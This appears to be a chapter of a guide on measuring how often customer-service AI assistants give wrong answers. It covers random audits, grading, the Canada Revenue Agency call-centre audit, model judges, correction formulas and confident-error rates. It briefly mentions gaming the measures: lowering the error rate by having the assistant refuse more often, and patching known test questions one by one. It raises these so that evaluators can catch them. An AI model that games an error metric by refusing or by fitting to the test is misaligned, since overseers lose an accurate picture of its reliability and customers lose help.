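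Review speed is also hard to interpret. A clerk who approves a draft in 30 seconds may know the returns policy well or may have barely read the draft. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on correct ones, so a manager could not have used the timings to find the errors. Time spent on the whole task had almost no correlation with accuracy before adjusting for other differences between workers. After adjustment, slower workers missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

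A short review time can show that careful checking was impossible. If a lookup takes 40 seconds, a clerk who spends one minute on a draft has time to look up only one of its 12 claims. Unless something points her to the false claim or she recognises it on sight, her chance of catching it is about 8%. A longer review allows more checking but doesn't show that she did any.

Agreement between reviewers is not a safe substitute either. Beck and colleagues warn that it can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion, which may have led them all to the same mistake, as when two clerks both approve "30 days". To tell a good model from an inattentive reviewer, a company has to measure either p or d separately, for example by planting errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

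## Auditing a sample of answers against the truth

A company can measure its AI's error rate directly by checking a random sample of real answers against the correct ones. The result doesn't depend on a customer or clerk noticing the errors. Auditing an answer costs far more than collecting a survey reply, but an audit needs far fewer answers than a survey needs replies.

### Deciding what counts as an error

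The auditors need a written definition of a material error before they see any answers, with examples from the company's own business. They also need severity levels, since a wasted trip and a lost refund shouldn't count the same. A shoe shop might use these:

| Severity | What could happen if the customer relies on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | She loses time | The chatbot gives the wrong closing time |
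| Serious | She loses money or a right that the shop could still restore | The chatbot says she has 30 days to return sale boots, and the limit is 14 |
| Severe | She suffers harm that nobody can easily undo | The chatbot says a waterproofing spray is safe to use in a closed room |

An error's severity level should depend on what could happen to a customer who acts on the answer, because the auditors usually won't know what the customer did. A team that sets the levels after seeing the results may be tempted to call the most common error minor.

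Auditors should count refusals separately. "I can't help with that, please call us" isn't false, but if nobody counts such replies, a team can lower its error rate by making the assistant refuse more questions.

### Drawing the sample

Auditors should draw the sample at random from all the answers the assistant gave in a period such as a month. Complaints, low ratings and escalated conversations are poor substitutes because they over-represent errors that somebody noticed. Auditors also need to see the earlier part of each conversation, since the correct answer may depend on something the customer has already mentioned, such as that her boots were in the sale.

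A simple random sample may contain few answers on the topics that matter most. Suppose 10% of the shop's answers are about refunds and 15% of those are wrong. A sample of 400 would include about 40 refund answers, and the margin of error on their error rate would be about 11 points. The shop could instead draw 200 refund answers and 200 others. If the auditors find 30 errors among the refund answers and 8 among the others, the error rates are 15% and 4%, and the margin of error for refunds falls to about 5 points.

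The overall error rate is not 38 out of 400, or 9.5%, because refund answers make up half of this sample but only a tenth of what customers receive. Weighting each group by its real share gives

0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.1%,

with a margin of 2.5 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have had a margin of about 2.2 points, so the extra draws cost a little precision on the overall figure.

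### Establishing the right answer first

An auditor who reads "You have 30 days" before opening the returns policy may look for a rule that fits it. So she should first receive only the customer's side of the conversation and any facts about the order. She looks up the policy in force at the time and writes down what a correct answer must contain. For the boots, she might write "14 days from delivery, unworn, refund to the original card". She reads the chatbot's reply only after writing this down, and without knowing which version of the assistant wrote it.

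The right answer has to come from the policy itself or from someone with authority to interpret it. What staff usually tell customers can be wrong, as the Canadian case below shows. When two of the company's documents contradict each other on a question, the auditors should report that question separately, because an assistant can't be right about a rule the company hasn't settled.

### Grading accuracy and completeness

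An answer is accurate if nothing in it is materially false, and complete if it contains every point on the auditor's list. Telling a customer "You have 14 days" to return her boots is accurate, but it is incomplete if the shop doesn't accept boots worn outdoors. She may post back a worn pair and get no refund. Either failure counts as a material error, but grading accuracy and completeness separately is useful because the remedies differ. A false statement may come from an outdated page, while an omission may come from an instruction to keep replies short.

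Two people should grade each answer without seeing each other's grades, then settle disagreements by checking the policy. The company should keep the original grades and calculate what share of the errors found by either grader were found by both. This is more informative than the overall rate of agreement, which can be high even when the grades are poor. If two graders each marked 9% of answers as wrong at random, they would agree on 84% of answers, nearly all of them answers that both had passed.

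This work is slow. If each grader spends 15 minutes on an answer, a sample of 400 takes 200 hours. In the earlier worked example, though, version B saved 2,000 staff hours a month because staff checked fewer drafts, and a monthly audit would use a tenth of that. (A language model can do some of the grading, if people measure its mistakes first.)

### How many answers to check

Suppose the auditors find 36 errors in a simple random sample of 400 answers. The error rate is 9%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

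1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 400) = 2.8 percentage points.

The company should report the range, about 6% to 12%, along with the 9%. The margin of error is practically the same whether the 400 answers come from 100,000 or from 10 million. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

| What the company wants to establish | Answers to audit |
|---|---|
| An error rate near 9%, to within 2.8 points | 400 |
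| An error rate near 9%, to within 1.4 points | 1,600 |
| A difference between 5% and 9% | 640 per version |
| A difference between 4% and 5% | 6,700 per version |
| A severe error rate below 1%, if the audit finds none | 300 |
| A severe error rate below 0.1%, if the audit finds none | 3,000 |

The sample sizes in the rows on differences give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 400 answers per version, its chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 9% one would be about 60%. Even 640 answers per version is far fewer than the 112,000 survey replies per version that the same comparison needed when customers noticed a fifth of the errors and both versions were equally pleasant.

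The company can save more work by giving both versions the same questions. Suppose both versions get 4% of the questions wrong, only the first gets another 1% wrong, and only the second gets another 5% wrong. The error rates are again 5% and 9%, but about 290 questions are now enough, so the auditors have to establish 290 right answers instead of 1,280. This works best for single questions, because in a long conversation the customer's next message depends on the assistant's last answer.

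Severe errors need a separate calculation because an audit may find none. If 1% of answers contained a severe error, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate could therefore still be near 1% after a clean sample of 300, which would mean about 1,000 severe errors a month for a company with 100,000 monthly cases. When an audit finds no severe errors in n answers, the upper limit on their rate is about 3/n, so a manager needs the sample size to interpret the result.

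### Errors that both auditors miss

Auditors miss errors too, and having two of them makes it possible to estimate how many. Suppose that in an audit of 640 answers one auditor finds 40 errors and the other finds 35, with 28 in common. Together they have found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47. The first auditor caught 28 of the second's 35 errors, or 80%. If she caught 80% of all the errors, the total is 40/0.8 = 50, so the pair missed about three. In general,

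estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals, marking them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The formula assumes that an error one auditor misses is no harder than average for the other to find, but some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose another 20 answers misapply the rule on discount codes, and both auditors misunderstand that rule in the same way. The sample now contains 70 errors, but the auditors still find 40 and 35, with 28 in common, so the estimate is still 50. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

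Auditors with different backgrounds, such as a refunds clerk and someone who helped write the policy, are less likely to share a misunderstanding. The company could also ask a specialist to check some of the 593 answers that both auditors passed. If she found four errors in 100 of them, the full set would probably contain about 24, although the margin of error on such a small sample would be wide.

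### The Canada Revenue Agency's figures

*Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025) compared the agency's service metrics with the accuracy of its answers. The audit mostly covered people answering telephones and included only a small test of AI. The agency collects taxes and pays benefits, and its staff answered about 10.4 million calls in the year to March 2025.

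The agency reported that, on average, 77% of callers were satisfied with their call. This figure came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls and left out everyone who failed to reach an agent. The agency also had reviewers listen to more than 132,000 recorded calls that year, and it had reported accuracy and call quality above 87% since 2019.

The auditors drew three samples of their own. Between February and May 2025, they placed 167 calls and asked up to five general questions in each. They listened to 153 of the agency's recordings, 51 for each of three subject areas. They also rechecked 51 evaluations by the agency's reviewers. The table shows the results for the first two samples.

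| | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test calls, general questions: accurate | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Test calls, general questions: complete | 17% | 33% | 31% |
| Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, general questions: complete | 38% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account: accurate | 93% | 98% | 71% |
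| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account: complete | 86% | 90% | 61% |

The benefits column shows why completeness is worth grading separately from accuracy. More than half of the answers to the auditors' test questions were accurate, but only a third were complete.

### Why 17% and 87% can both be right

The two figures describe different mixtures of questions. About 80% of the calls that agents answer concern the caller's own account, such as the status of a benefit application. The auditors' test calls included no such questions. Weighting the recorded results by the number of calls in each area gives an accuracy of about 84% and a completeness of about 77% across all calls. With 153 recordings, the margin of error on the accuracy figure is about 7 points, so the agency's 87% is a believable average, but it was a poor estimate of the accuracy that someone with a general question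 about their own taxes could expect.

Those errors were also hard for callers to notice. About 45% of the questions in the recorded calls were about the agency's online portal, where callers can usually test the advice at once, but they may not discover a wrong answer about a tax credit until the agency reviews the return. At a hearing after the audit, the MP Gérard Deltell described a taxpayer who repeats an agent's wrong information on a return in good faith and later receives a bill, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*.

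The mixture doesn't explain why agents did so much worse on the auditors' general questions about individual taxes (17%) than on real callers' (50%). Chance may explain part of the gap. The percentages for recorded individual-tax calls are consistent with 4 accurate calls out of 8 for general questions and 40 out of 43 for account questions. With only eight general-question calls, the true rate could be roughly 20% to 80%. Real callers also ask some easy general questions, such as how to contact another part of the agency, while the auditors asked only about tax and benefit rules.

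The agency's reviewers had missed problems as well, mostly omissions. In the auditors' third sample, they had passed 87% of the individual-tax calls, 80% of the benefits calls and 100% of the business calls as accurate and complete. The auditors judged 84%, 80% and 90% of these calls accurate, but only 74%, 60% and 50% complete. These percentages are consistent with a split of 31, 10 and 10 calls, which would mean that the reviewers passed 45 of the 51 calls and that at least 11 of those 45 were incomplete. One reviewer marked a call as accurate after assessing only one of the agent's responses, and the others were wrong.

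### Does a larger sample settle it?

The Canada Revenue Agency and Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for it, responded to the audit partly by pointing to sample sizes. The agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) notes that only 50 of the 167 test calls were about individual taxes, and gives the agency's own accuracy figure as 92%, based on more than 100,000 recordings a year. Long told MPs that he would "take the 100,000 sample over 167 any day" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2025).

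Fifty calls are enough to show a very large problem. If we treat the 50 results as independent, a rate of 17% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%, far below 87%. A sample of 100,000 has a margin of about 0.2 points, but that margin covers only sampling error. If reviewers overlook omissions, they will overlook them in 100,000 calls as they do in 51, and the average will still be wrong despite its small margin.

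Long was right that the 17% doesn't describe all calls. Deltell told the agency's commissioner that callers received incorrect information "four times out of five", which is true only of the auditors' general questions about individual taxes. The agency's own accuracy rate of 94% has a similar problem. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for the October hearing, applies that rate to account-specific calls in one place and to all 130,000 reviews in another. An accuracy figure should always come with a description of the questions it covers.

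The agency reported spending more than 130,000 hours on its evaluations in 2024–25, or about an hour per call. They led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. For a national accuracy figure, having two people independently grade a few thousand calls would have taken less time and been more reliable. The agency also reviewed so many calls in order to assess every agent, but the auditors found that the feedback was often just a brief note or some website links. They also found no action to correct the information when a reviewer discovered that an agent had misinformed a caller. A company that audits its chatbot should plan from the start to correct serious errors with the affected customers, who may still be relying on the wrong answers.

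### What the agency rewarded

In an agent's performance appraisal, completeness and accuracy together counted for 9% of the score, so an agent who got no marks for either could in principle still score 91%. Average handle time and keeping to the schedule counted for 22.5% each. The rest included identity checks, communication and behaviour.

The MP Sébastien Lemire raised a version of this point with the agency at the October hearing. According to the openparliament.ca transcript, an official replied that quality made up 45% of the appraisal. But accuracy and completeness account for only 9 of those 45 points.

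These weights give agents a reason not to look things up. After reaching an agent, test callers to the general enquiry lines spent 27% of their time on hold while the agent searched for information or transferred the call. An agent who guesses finishes sooner and improves their handle time. The audit doesn't show that the weights caused the wrong answers. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Auditor General Karen Hogan blamed both a lack of tools and too little emphasis on accuracy. The agency accepted the recommendations and promised to review the appraisal system by September 2026.

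Complaints about the contact centres rose 145% in three years, but there were still only 4,104 in 2024–25, against more than ten million answered calls. The average wait had also doubled in a year to 31 minutes, so many callers may have been complaining about the wait. Complaints about the agency climbed another 27% in 2025–26, with taxpayers citing long waits, delayed processing and poor communication (Niari, 2026, *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report*). These figures don't show whether the answers have become more accurate.

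### Six questions for a chatbot

The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, and unnamed publicly available AI tools six questions, two from each subject area. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, and the public tools answered five.

Hogan told MPs that Charlie did poorly on business questions because the agency had given it only general information about personal income tax. By her account, the low score reflects missing content more than poor use of the content Charlie had. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada doesn't report whether Charlie gave false answers or failed to answer. The difference matters because a customer who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

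Six questions are too few to rank the tools, because two equally accurate tools could easily differ by this much by chance. The test does show that an official chatbot can lack basic information the public would expect it to have, and that someone can discover this in an afternoon.

The agency has since promoted a newer chatbot based on generative AI. Its briefing for MPs gave adoption figures for this chatbot, reporting that it had answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025 and that chat volume was up 243% on the year before. The agency also planned to triple the number of web pages the chatbot draws on, to more than 18,000, which should help with the kind of gap Hogan described. Global News (2025) reports that the agency was looking to AI and better training to make its human agents' answers more accurate too. To find out whether AI helps, the agency would need to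 measure accuracy on the same kinds of question before and after the change. Companies that replace staff with an assistant need the same comparison, because a 9% error rate may be better or worse than the staff's.

### Test questions and real traffic

The Canadian auditors used both prepared questions and recordings of real calls, and an audit of an AI assistant can do the same.

An auditor who prepares a question in advance has time to establish the right answer and can ask the same question many times. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 2—Call Centres*, a 2017 audit of the same agency, found that agents gave wrong information almost 30% of the time, well above the rate in the agency's own tests. According to Blacklock's Reporter's *CRA Won’t Pay For Mistakes*, one question was when the agency would start collecting a tax debt if the taxpayer was objecting to it. The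 right answer was 90 days after the appeal decision, but 52% of agents got it wrong, including one who said it "could take a couple of weeks".

Asking the same questions repeatedly can also reveal a specific gap in training. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* describes how a US inspector general's staff visited local tax offices unannounced and asked three set questions. One was how to recover a share of a joint refund after the tax authority has used it to pay a spouse's old debt. Office employees answered it wrongly on 20 visits. A company can go further with a chatbot by asking each question in 20 different wordings to see whether the answer changes.

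But whoever writes the questions also chooses how hard they are, so the share of wrong answers is not the error rate customers experience. A prepared list will also lack the muddled, half-finished questions people type and the ones nobody at the company thought of. Test calls can't easily cover account questions either, because the caller has to prove who they are.

Audits are also more reliable when they are a surprise. At a 2017 House of Commons hearing, MPs heard that the agency's internal tests were unreliable partly because agents usually knew when someone was monitoring them. A chatbot audit has a similar problem if developers know the test questions and correct those answers one by one. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether the questions were fair. The Western Standard reports that Hogan's office refused to publish its 2025 questions,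 although her predecessor had released several in 2017. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the difficulty of the questions affected the 17% result.

A random sample of real answers avoids these problems and gives the actual error rate. But it may miss rare but dangerous questions, and the right answer may depend on facts that the customer never mentioned. The sample also leaves out people who never got an answer. In 2024–25 the Canadian agency's telephone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent, so recordings of conversations with agents could not include questions from those calls. Likewise, if customers have given up asking a chatbot about refunds, its log won't contain the questions they would have asked.

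A company can test the AI before every release on a set of prepared questions, including rare but dangerous ones, and audit real answers every month. When the audit finds a new kind of error, the team can add similar questions to the set. If scores on the prepared questions keep rising while the audited error rate stays the same, the team has probably fixed little beyond those particular answers.

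## Using a model to check answers and correcting for its mistakes

Human auditors can't check answers as fast as an assistant produces them. If two people spend 15 minutes each on an answer, checking all 100,000 of the example company's monthly answers takes 50,000 hours, which is a month's full-time work for more than 300 people. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined output of more than 400 fact-checking organisations at about 110,000 checks a year, roughly what the company would need every month.

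A model judge is a language model that grades another system's answers. It can check every answer on the day the assistant sends it, so teams can track errors by topic and spot a sudden rise. But the judge makes mistakes too, so the share of answers it flags can be far from the share that are wrong.

### How a model judge works

Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot replies, "Yes, you can return your sale boots. You have 30 days from delivery, and we'll refund your original card." The judge splits the reply into claims it can check separately: the shop takes back sale boots, the limit is 30 days from delivery, and the refund goes to the original card. It then retrieves evidence for each claim, here the returns policy, and labels the claim true, false or unsure. A rule combines the labels, for example by flagging the answer if any material claim is false.

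OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document published with the model, describes a judge of this kind. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, and o3 with web access then checked them in batches of ten.

The judge can make a mistake at each step. If it drops the word "sale" when it splits the reply, it will mark 30 days as correct, because that is the limit for full-price shoes. If it retrieves the same outdated page that caused the chatbot's error, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. To catch omissions, the judge also needs a list of what a correct answer must contain, like the one the human auditors write.

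Small mistakes add up when the judge combines its labels for individual claims to grade a whole answer. If it wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag about 5% of correct answers that make five claims and about 18% of those that make 20.

### Correcting the flagged rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. Some of the flagged answers are real errors and others are false alarms, so

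flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true error rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. (They measure accuracy instead of error, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers passed.)

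Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. It would flag 8.25% of answers from version A of the company's assistant, which has a true error rate of 5%, and 10.85% from version B, which has a true error rate of 9%. The flagged rates rank the two versions correctly but shrink the gap from 4 percentage points to 2.6. For version B, the correction gives (0.1085 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0585 / 0.65 = 9%.

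For version A, more than half of the flags are false alarms, because correct answers far outnumber wrong ones and some are flagged by mistake. The estimated error rate is therefore sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the true specificity were 94% and the company assumed 95%, it would estimate version A's error rate at about 6.5% instead of 5%.

### When better writing also fools the judge

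Version B's replies are warmer and more confident, and customers notice fewer of its errors. The judge may also detect fewer of them. Suppose the judge's sensitivity falls to 40% on version B's answers while its specificity stays at 95%.

| | Version A | Version B, judge unaffected | Version B, judge fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 40% |
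| Wrong answers flagged per month | 3,500 | 6,300 | 3,600 |
| Correct answers flagged per month | 4,750 | 4,550 | 4,550 |
| **Flagged rate** | **8.25%** | **10.85%** | **8.15%** |
| Corrected rate, assuming 70% sensitivity | 5.0% | 9.0% | 4.8% |

Version B now looks slightly better than version A. If the company measured the judge only on version A's answers, the correction doesn't help, because it turns version B's 8.15% into 4.8%. With the judge's sensitivity on version B's answers, the formula gives 0.0315 / 0.35 = 9%.

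Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two larger models judged the answers. Fiedler summarised the judges' quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often.

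| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences in maths could be due to chance, but those in biology are too large for that. When Fiedler used one model's figures to correct both models' scores, one comparison came out in the wrong direction with high confidence. J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so a small J magnifies the effect of any mismatch between the two models. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

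OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when its judge flagged more facts as fabricated in GPT-5.5's answers than in those of the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the chats was causing false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models, so it could not tell how much of the increase was real.

The company therefore has to test the judge against a human audit of each version, and repeat the test whenever it changes the judge. Measuring sensitivity takes a large audit, because only wrong answers count toward it. A random audit of 400 of version A's answers would contain about 20 errors, and a sensitivity of 70% measured on 20 errors has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference includes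 zero, the judge may still treat the two models differently, since a small audit will nearly always produce such an interval.

### Combining a small audit with a large machine-graded set

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a model's labels without having to trust them. The company starts from the error rate that people found in a random sample and uses the judge only to correct for an unlucky draw. In the version called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested,

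estimated rate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all answers − flagged rate in the sample).

Suppose auditors check 400 of version B's answers and find 36 errors, or 9%. The judge, which has a sensitivity of 70%, flags 12.5% of those 400 answers but 10.85% of all 100,000. The sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than the full set, so the estimate should be lower than 9%. The number λ determines how much lower, and the method sets it to minimize the margin of error. Here λ is about 0.55, which gives 9% + 0.55 × (10.85% − 12.5%) = 8.1%.

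A bad judge doesn't bias this estimate, because it makes the same kinds of mistake in the sample as in the rest of the answers, and these mistakes cancel out on average. If the judge's flags are barely correlated with the auditors' findings, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the one from the audit alone.

The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for version B's 9% error rate. In each case, people checked the same 400 random answers and the judge graded all 100,000.

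| Method | Judge's sensitivity 70% | Judge's sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Human audit alone | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Correction formula | 3.8 points | 7.1 points |
| PPI++ | 2.2 points | 2.6 points |

With this judge, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than the human audit alone. Lee and colleagues also found that the formula beats a human-only audit only for some combinations of judge quality and true accuracy. PPI++ improves on the human audit in both columns, but not by much. With the better judge, it makes an audit of 400 answers about as precise as a human-only audit of 620.

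Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula remains valid when the human-checked answers have a different mix of right and wrong from the live traffic, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A company could therefore test its judge on a collection of known errors, which would take months to gather by random sampling. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the mix differs, because it assumes that the human-checked answers are typical of the live traffic.

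Fiedler is more cautious than Lee and colleagues about assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the biology results justify that caution. PPI++ is the safer choice for a company that already audits a random sample of each version.

### Length, style and a preference for the judge's own work

Judges can reward long answers. HealthBench, a test of health conversations, gives an answer points for meeting criteria written for each case, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI now subtracts points for length, and that adjustment changes which model scores higher. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1 before the adjustment. GPT-5.1's answers were longer, averaging about 4,200 characters against 2,900 for GPT-5, and after the adjustment it scored 50.9 to GPT-5's 57.7. The adjusted scores aren't necessarily the true ones, because some of the extra text may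 have been useful to patients.

Measuring the share of claims that are wrong can also reward padding. If a reply makes four claims and only the deadline is wrong, the error rate is 25%. Adding six obvious truths, such as advice to pack the boots carefully, lowers the rate to 10%, but the customer still has the wrong deadline. For customer service, the share of answers with at least one material error is the better measure.

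There is less evidence on how style affects a model's judgement. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, an AI judge often did not choose the revision that had fixed the problem and seemed to favour changes of style. Saju and colleagues had five models classify 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. All five misclassified claims stated as fact more often than claims expressed as opinion. This suggests that models may be poor at catching confident errors, but the factual claims may have been harder to classify, and the models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are now old.

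Judges may also favour their own answers, or those of other models from the same developer, so evaluators commonly use judges from several developers. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026), four judges from three model families graded banking documents written by four models. All four put the same model last, about a point below the others on a five-point scale, but they agreed much less on finer distinctions. The average correlation between two judges was only 0.52 on whether a banker could act on the document, which was one of the qualities they agreed on most.

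Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so even close agreement between judges would not show that they were right. A judge's accuracy can also vary for reasons other than favoring answers from its own model family. In Fiedler's biology test, the Gemma judge was much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, but so was the judge from Mistral, an unrelated developer.

### How laboratories measure factual errors

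For its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had four models with web browsing answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, then used a judge with web access to find factual errors. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
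| GPT-5 main (its successor) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking (its successor) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-5 main also made fewer correct claims than GPT-4o (last column), so some of its improvement may come from making fewer claims. GPT-5 thinking improved far more, with only a small drop in correct claims.

These are flagged rates, not corrected for the judge's mistakes. OpenAI had people check claims that the judge had extracted, and they agreed with its verdict 75% of the time. When OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This suggests that the judge is reasonably sensitive, and it shows that human labels aren't always correct. But the 75% figure doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, so it can't be used in the correction formula. If the checked claims were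 typical, the judge and human checkers would disagree on about 25% of all claims, roughly twice the highest flagged rate in the table.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including tax and law. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* cautions that the models used to detect the errors "may make errors themselves". A flagged rate that low shows that these models raised few false alarms, but not how many errors they missed. If they caught only half of the errors, the true rate could be almost 2%.

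OpenAI's 2026 reports put more weight on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing a factual error. On these, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. In a hypothetical case where errors are independent and 10% of claims are wrong, 65% of ten-claim answers contain an error. If the share of wrong claims falls to 7.7% but answers grow to 12 or 13 claims, about 63% still contain one.

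The Verge (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine and law. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, where error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

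Flagged conversations can show whether a known problem has gone away, and OpenAI separately measures how often a new model repeats the specific error the user reported. But flagged conversations contain only errors that somebody noticed. They may also make a new model look better than it is. Two equally accurate models make different mistakes, so a new model will correctly answer many of the questions an older one got wrong. This matters most when the flagged answers came from the older model in the comparison.

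Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on fixed sets of hard questions with known answers. The model got 60.1% right on one set, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Known answers remove much of the uncertainty about whether the judge graded correctly, but a score on questions chosen to be hard doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive a wrong answer.

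### Replaying old conversations before a release

A laboratory can also estimate how a new model will behave on real traffic before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge then labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same judge on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

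The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. The same judge graded both the simulation and the real traffic, so a good forecast shows only that the judge flagged similar shares of both, and any error the judge always misses would not be counted in either.

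Rare errors are particularly hard for a judge to count. In its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI played down an apparent increase in fabricated facts, partly because its judge for that category has low precision, meaning many of its flags are false alarms. The judge in the worked example would have the same problem if only one answer in 200 were wrong. It would flag about 5% of all answers, and only one flag in 15 would be right.

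A company with its own chat logs can copy the method by having version B answer last month's questions before any customer sees it, running the judge on all the replies, and having people audit a random few hundred of them. The auditors can reuse the right answers they established when checking version A's replies to the same questions. The simulation covers only the next reply, not how customers respond or where the conversation goes afterwards.

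A company without logs could start from public conversations. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 chats from the public WildChat collection, and Williams and colleagues found the resulting forecasts weaker but still informative. A shop launching its first chatbot would probably learn more from its staff's old emails, which contain its own customers' questions.

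## Measuring how often an answer is both confident and wrong

An audit's error rate counts a hedged mistake and a flat assertion alike, though only the hedge gives the customer a reason to look further. The confident-error rate separates them:

confident-error rate = answers with a material error and no sign of doubt / all answers.

The earlier audit found 36 errors in 400 of version B's answers. Suppose the wording in 12 of those 36 casts doubt on the false claim. The error rate is still 9%, but the confident-error rate is 24/400, or 6%. At 100,000 answers a month, the assistant gives customers about 6,000 answers that are both confident and wrong.

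### Labelling doubt in ordinary prose

Customer service replies rarely state confidence as a percentage, so someone has to judge it from the wording. The confidence label should apply to the false claim, because doubt elsewhere in the reply doesn't warn the customer about that claim.

| Reply about the sale boots | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days." | Confident | No doubt expressed |
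| "I think it's 30 days, but check the terms." | Doubtful | The doubt concerns the deadline |
| "You have 30 days. Refunds usually take about a week." | Confident | The doubt concerns the refund |
| "You have 30 days", above a standing notice that AI can make mistakes | Confident | The notice appears under every reply |
| "Our returns page gives 30 days." | Confident | Naming a source isn't a sign of doubt |
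| "Were the boots in the sale?" | No claim | The assistant is asking for a missing fact |

Graders should label how confident an answer sounds before they learn whether it is right. Someone who knows that 30 days is wrong may read "normally 30 days" as a warning, when most customers would read it as the rule. The company also needs a written policy on how to label words like "normally" and "should". It can base this on a small test that asks customers which phrasings would make them check the answer.

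### Calibration and what its average hides

To measure calibration, the company can have the assistant attach a percentage to each answer, hidden from customers, and compare it with the audit. These figures for version B are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 300 | 279 | 93% | 5 points too confident |
| 90% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 5 points too confident |
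| 70% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 15 points too doubtful |

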